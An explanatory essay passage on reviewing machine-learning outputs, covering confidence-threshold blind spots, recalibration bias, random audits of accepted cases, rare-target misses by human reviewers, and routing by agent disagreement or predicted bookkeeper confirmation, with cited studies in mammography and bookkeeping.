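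A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that updating a model that uses the same scale improved its scores for cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but not for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of these interval cancers would have gone to a single reader with a reassuring score. Some were probably invisible or absent at screening, so they aren't all failures of the AI.

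### The blind spot in threshold review

When a person reviews only the outputs below a confidence threshold, confident failures enter the records looking like correct entries, so it can be hard to tell an office with many of them from an office with few.

The lack of labels for accepted outputs also damages recalibration. Suppose the office that uses classifier B recalibrates it with the reviewers' labels. These cover only the 2,000 reviewed outputs, which have a confidence of 0.70 and are right 82% of the time. The classifier therefore appears underconfident, and in a two-class task the best temperature is about 0.56, which raises 0.70 to 0.82. The same temperature raises the confidence of the accepted outputs from 0.98 to 0.999, although only 92% of them are right, so recalibration makes the classifier more overconfident on the outputs that nobody reviews.

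A trial period in which people still check everything can reveal whether a system's threshold needs to change at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes running Google's mammography system at 12 sites of the UK's National Health Service without letting it influence care. The images differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold. If the software had been making decisions from the first day, the sites would have had fewer independent labels to reveal the problem.

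### Auditing accepted cases

After the trial period, the office can keep checking a random sample of what it accepts. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent cases contain no error is $(1-p)^n$. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time. An office that finds none in 300 can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. In general the upper limit is

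$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

or roughly $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without an error. One error among 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

An audit of this size would easily reveal classifier B's high error rate, since 300 of its accepted outputs should contain about 24 errors, compared with about six for classifier A. Even if the audit finds no errors, the error rate could be just under 1%, which is almost 80 errors among 8,000 accepted outputs. Those errors could also be concentrated in one kind of case. If 2% of the accepted cases came from a new supplier and 40% of those were wrong, the overall error rate would be only 0.8%, and the sample would contain about six of that supplier's documents.

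The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but invoices printed from one supplier's template are not. It also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches 90% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.1%. If the auditor sees the model's label beside a confidence of 99% and catches only 30% of errors, the limit is 3.3%. Auditors should therefore label the cases before they see the model's output.

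The audit labels can also make the recalibration data representative of everything the classifier labelled. If the office checks 400 of B's 8,000 accepted outputs at random, each should count 20 times in the fit, while each of the 2,000 reviewed outputs counts once. The fit can then show that 0.98 is too high.

### Searching for unknown unknowns

Random audits are a slow way to find rare kinds of confident failure. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Joshua Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost instead built a game in which online workers looked for web pages that a classifier would get wrong, such as pages with hateful or adult content that it would label harmless. The workers earned more when the classifier was more confident in its wrong label, so they had little reason to submit borderline cases.

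The players found more errors than conventional sampling did, and many more that the classifier had made with confidence. Many of the errors belonged to recognizable kinds of page that the classifier had missed entirely. These errors are especially useful because an engineer can add examples of the missing kind to the training data. The players could look anywhere, whereas Lakkaraju and colleagues' method for the same problem can find errors only among the cases the office already has.

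Neither kind of search can estimate an error rate, because both target failures. An office that finds 50 confident failures this way still needs the random audit to learn whether such failures occur in one case in a hundred or one in a million.

### Why reviewing everything is not a full remedy

If an office distrusts its model's confidence and has people check every output, they may miss rare errors, because people are worse at noticing things they seldom find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

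Later experiments disagreed about the cause. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect disappeared when participants could correct their last answer, which suggested that participants had been pressing the "no" key too quickly. In 2009, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that with more realistic images, people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves. Most of the later evidence suggests that people who rarely find a target start to demand stronger evidence before they report one, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more targets.

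Professionals show the effect too. In a 2013 study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers slipped into their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. They missed about 12% of the same cancers in a test where half the cases were positive. Newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

Good classifiers create these conditions. Of the 8,000 outputs that classifier A accepted, only 160 were wrong, or 2%. Suppose a reviewer checked them all and missed 30% of the errors. The reviewer would catch 112, or one for every 71 outputs checked, compared with one for every 2.6 in the low-confidence group. At €5 per review and €100 per error, the office would spend €40,000 to prevent €11,200 of harm. If the reviewer also changed 1.5% of the correct labels, this would add more errors than the review removed. The 30% is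 only a guide, because checking labels is a different task from looking for tools in luggage.

Hernström and colleagues, the MASAI researchers, say they showed radiologists the AI's risk scores to tell them how common cancer was in each group. They hoped this would make radiologists slower to recall women with low scores and quicker to recall women with high ones. If the scores rank cases well, this should improve results on average. But it also makes radiologists less likely to act on a cancer with a low AI score, so the AI's confident failures become harder to catch.

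### Sending cases to review when models disagree

An office can look for signs of error that the model's confidence doesn't reflect. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between two AI agents that fill in tables from reports of prostate cancer trials. Each table has 133 columns, for items such as the drug dose or the number of patients who died. One agent reads the whole publication, including images of the pages, and the other reads only the text passages it finds by searching. The researchers expected the agents to make partly different mistakes as a result. A third agent decides on the final value, and a separate check looks for it on the cited page.

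A person reviews the cells on which the agents disagree or which the check can't confirm. These were 15.6% of all cells, and 27% of them contained an error. They held 40% of all the errors. In every 1,000 cells, the person would review 156 and find about 42 errors, leaving about 63 in the other 844. Correcting every error in the queue would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, while checking the same number of random cells would raise it to 93.0%.

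Ahuja and colleagues assumed a perfect reviewer and used a language model to score the answers. They also didn't compare disagreement with a confidence score, so the results don't show which is better for choosing cells to review. Selecting cells by disagreement left 60% of the errors out of the queue, many of them in cells that both agents had left empty. Adding all such cells to the queue would raise accuracy to 98.0%, but the person would have to check 63% of the table.

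Software that predicts when a clinician will disagree with a model can serve a similar purpose. *AI clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) explored this with a chest X-ray system already in use, whose findings clinicians disputed 6.5% of the time on average. It concluded that the approach could balance risk against workload only if the prediction software raised fewer false alarms.

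### Predicting what a bookkeeper will confirm

In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) tried to predict when bookkeepers would correct a model's predictions. They work for Docyt, whose software assigns each financial transaction a category, a vendor and other details that a bookkeeper then confirms or corrects. Over six months, 483 bookkeepers left 71% of the model's predictions unchanged. Sinha and Pandey trained a second model to estimate the chance that a bookkeeper would confirm each prediction. It used the first model's confidence, how often people had confirmed past predictions for the same vendor, category and business, and whether the amount was unusual for the vendor.

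They tested it on businesses that it hadn't seen in training.

| | Raw confidence | Predicted confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for predicting corrections | 0.662 | 0.845 |
| Corrections left unreviewed when people check 20% of transactions | 36.3% | 29.1% |

Of the transactions sent to review, 92.5% needed a correction when predicted confirmation was used to select them, compared with about 83% (an estimate from the published figures) when raw confidence was used. Both methods therefore made good use of the bookkeepers' time.

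Sinha and Pandey's results suggest that the improvement came from better separation of the cases, although they credit better calibration. Recalibrating the raw confidence raised its AUROC only from 0.662 to 0.672, and only the order of the scores matters when people review the lowest 20%. The second model separates the cases better because it has information that the first model's confidence leaves out, such as which vendors' transactions people keep correcting. Probes on a language model's activations can help for a similar reason.

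Predicting confirmation is also different from predicting correctness. If bookkeepers habitually accept a certain wrong category, the second model will learn that those outputs are safe. Some corrections are wrong too. Among bookkeepers who rarely revised their own work, the researchers found one group whose corrections almost always stood and another whose colleagues nearly always overturned their corrections. A score based on speed and consistency rated the second group higher, so an office can't identify its best reviewers by how decisively they work.

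The researchers simulated the 20% rule on old records and have not yet tried it on live work. Once software started accepting the other 80%, people would stop confirming or correcting those transactions. The vendor histories would then come only from cases that the second model had flagged as doubtful, and if a trusted vendor changed what it sold, no bookkeeper would correct the first few invoices.
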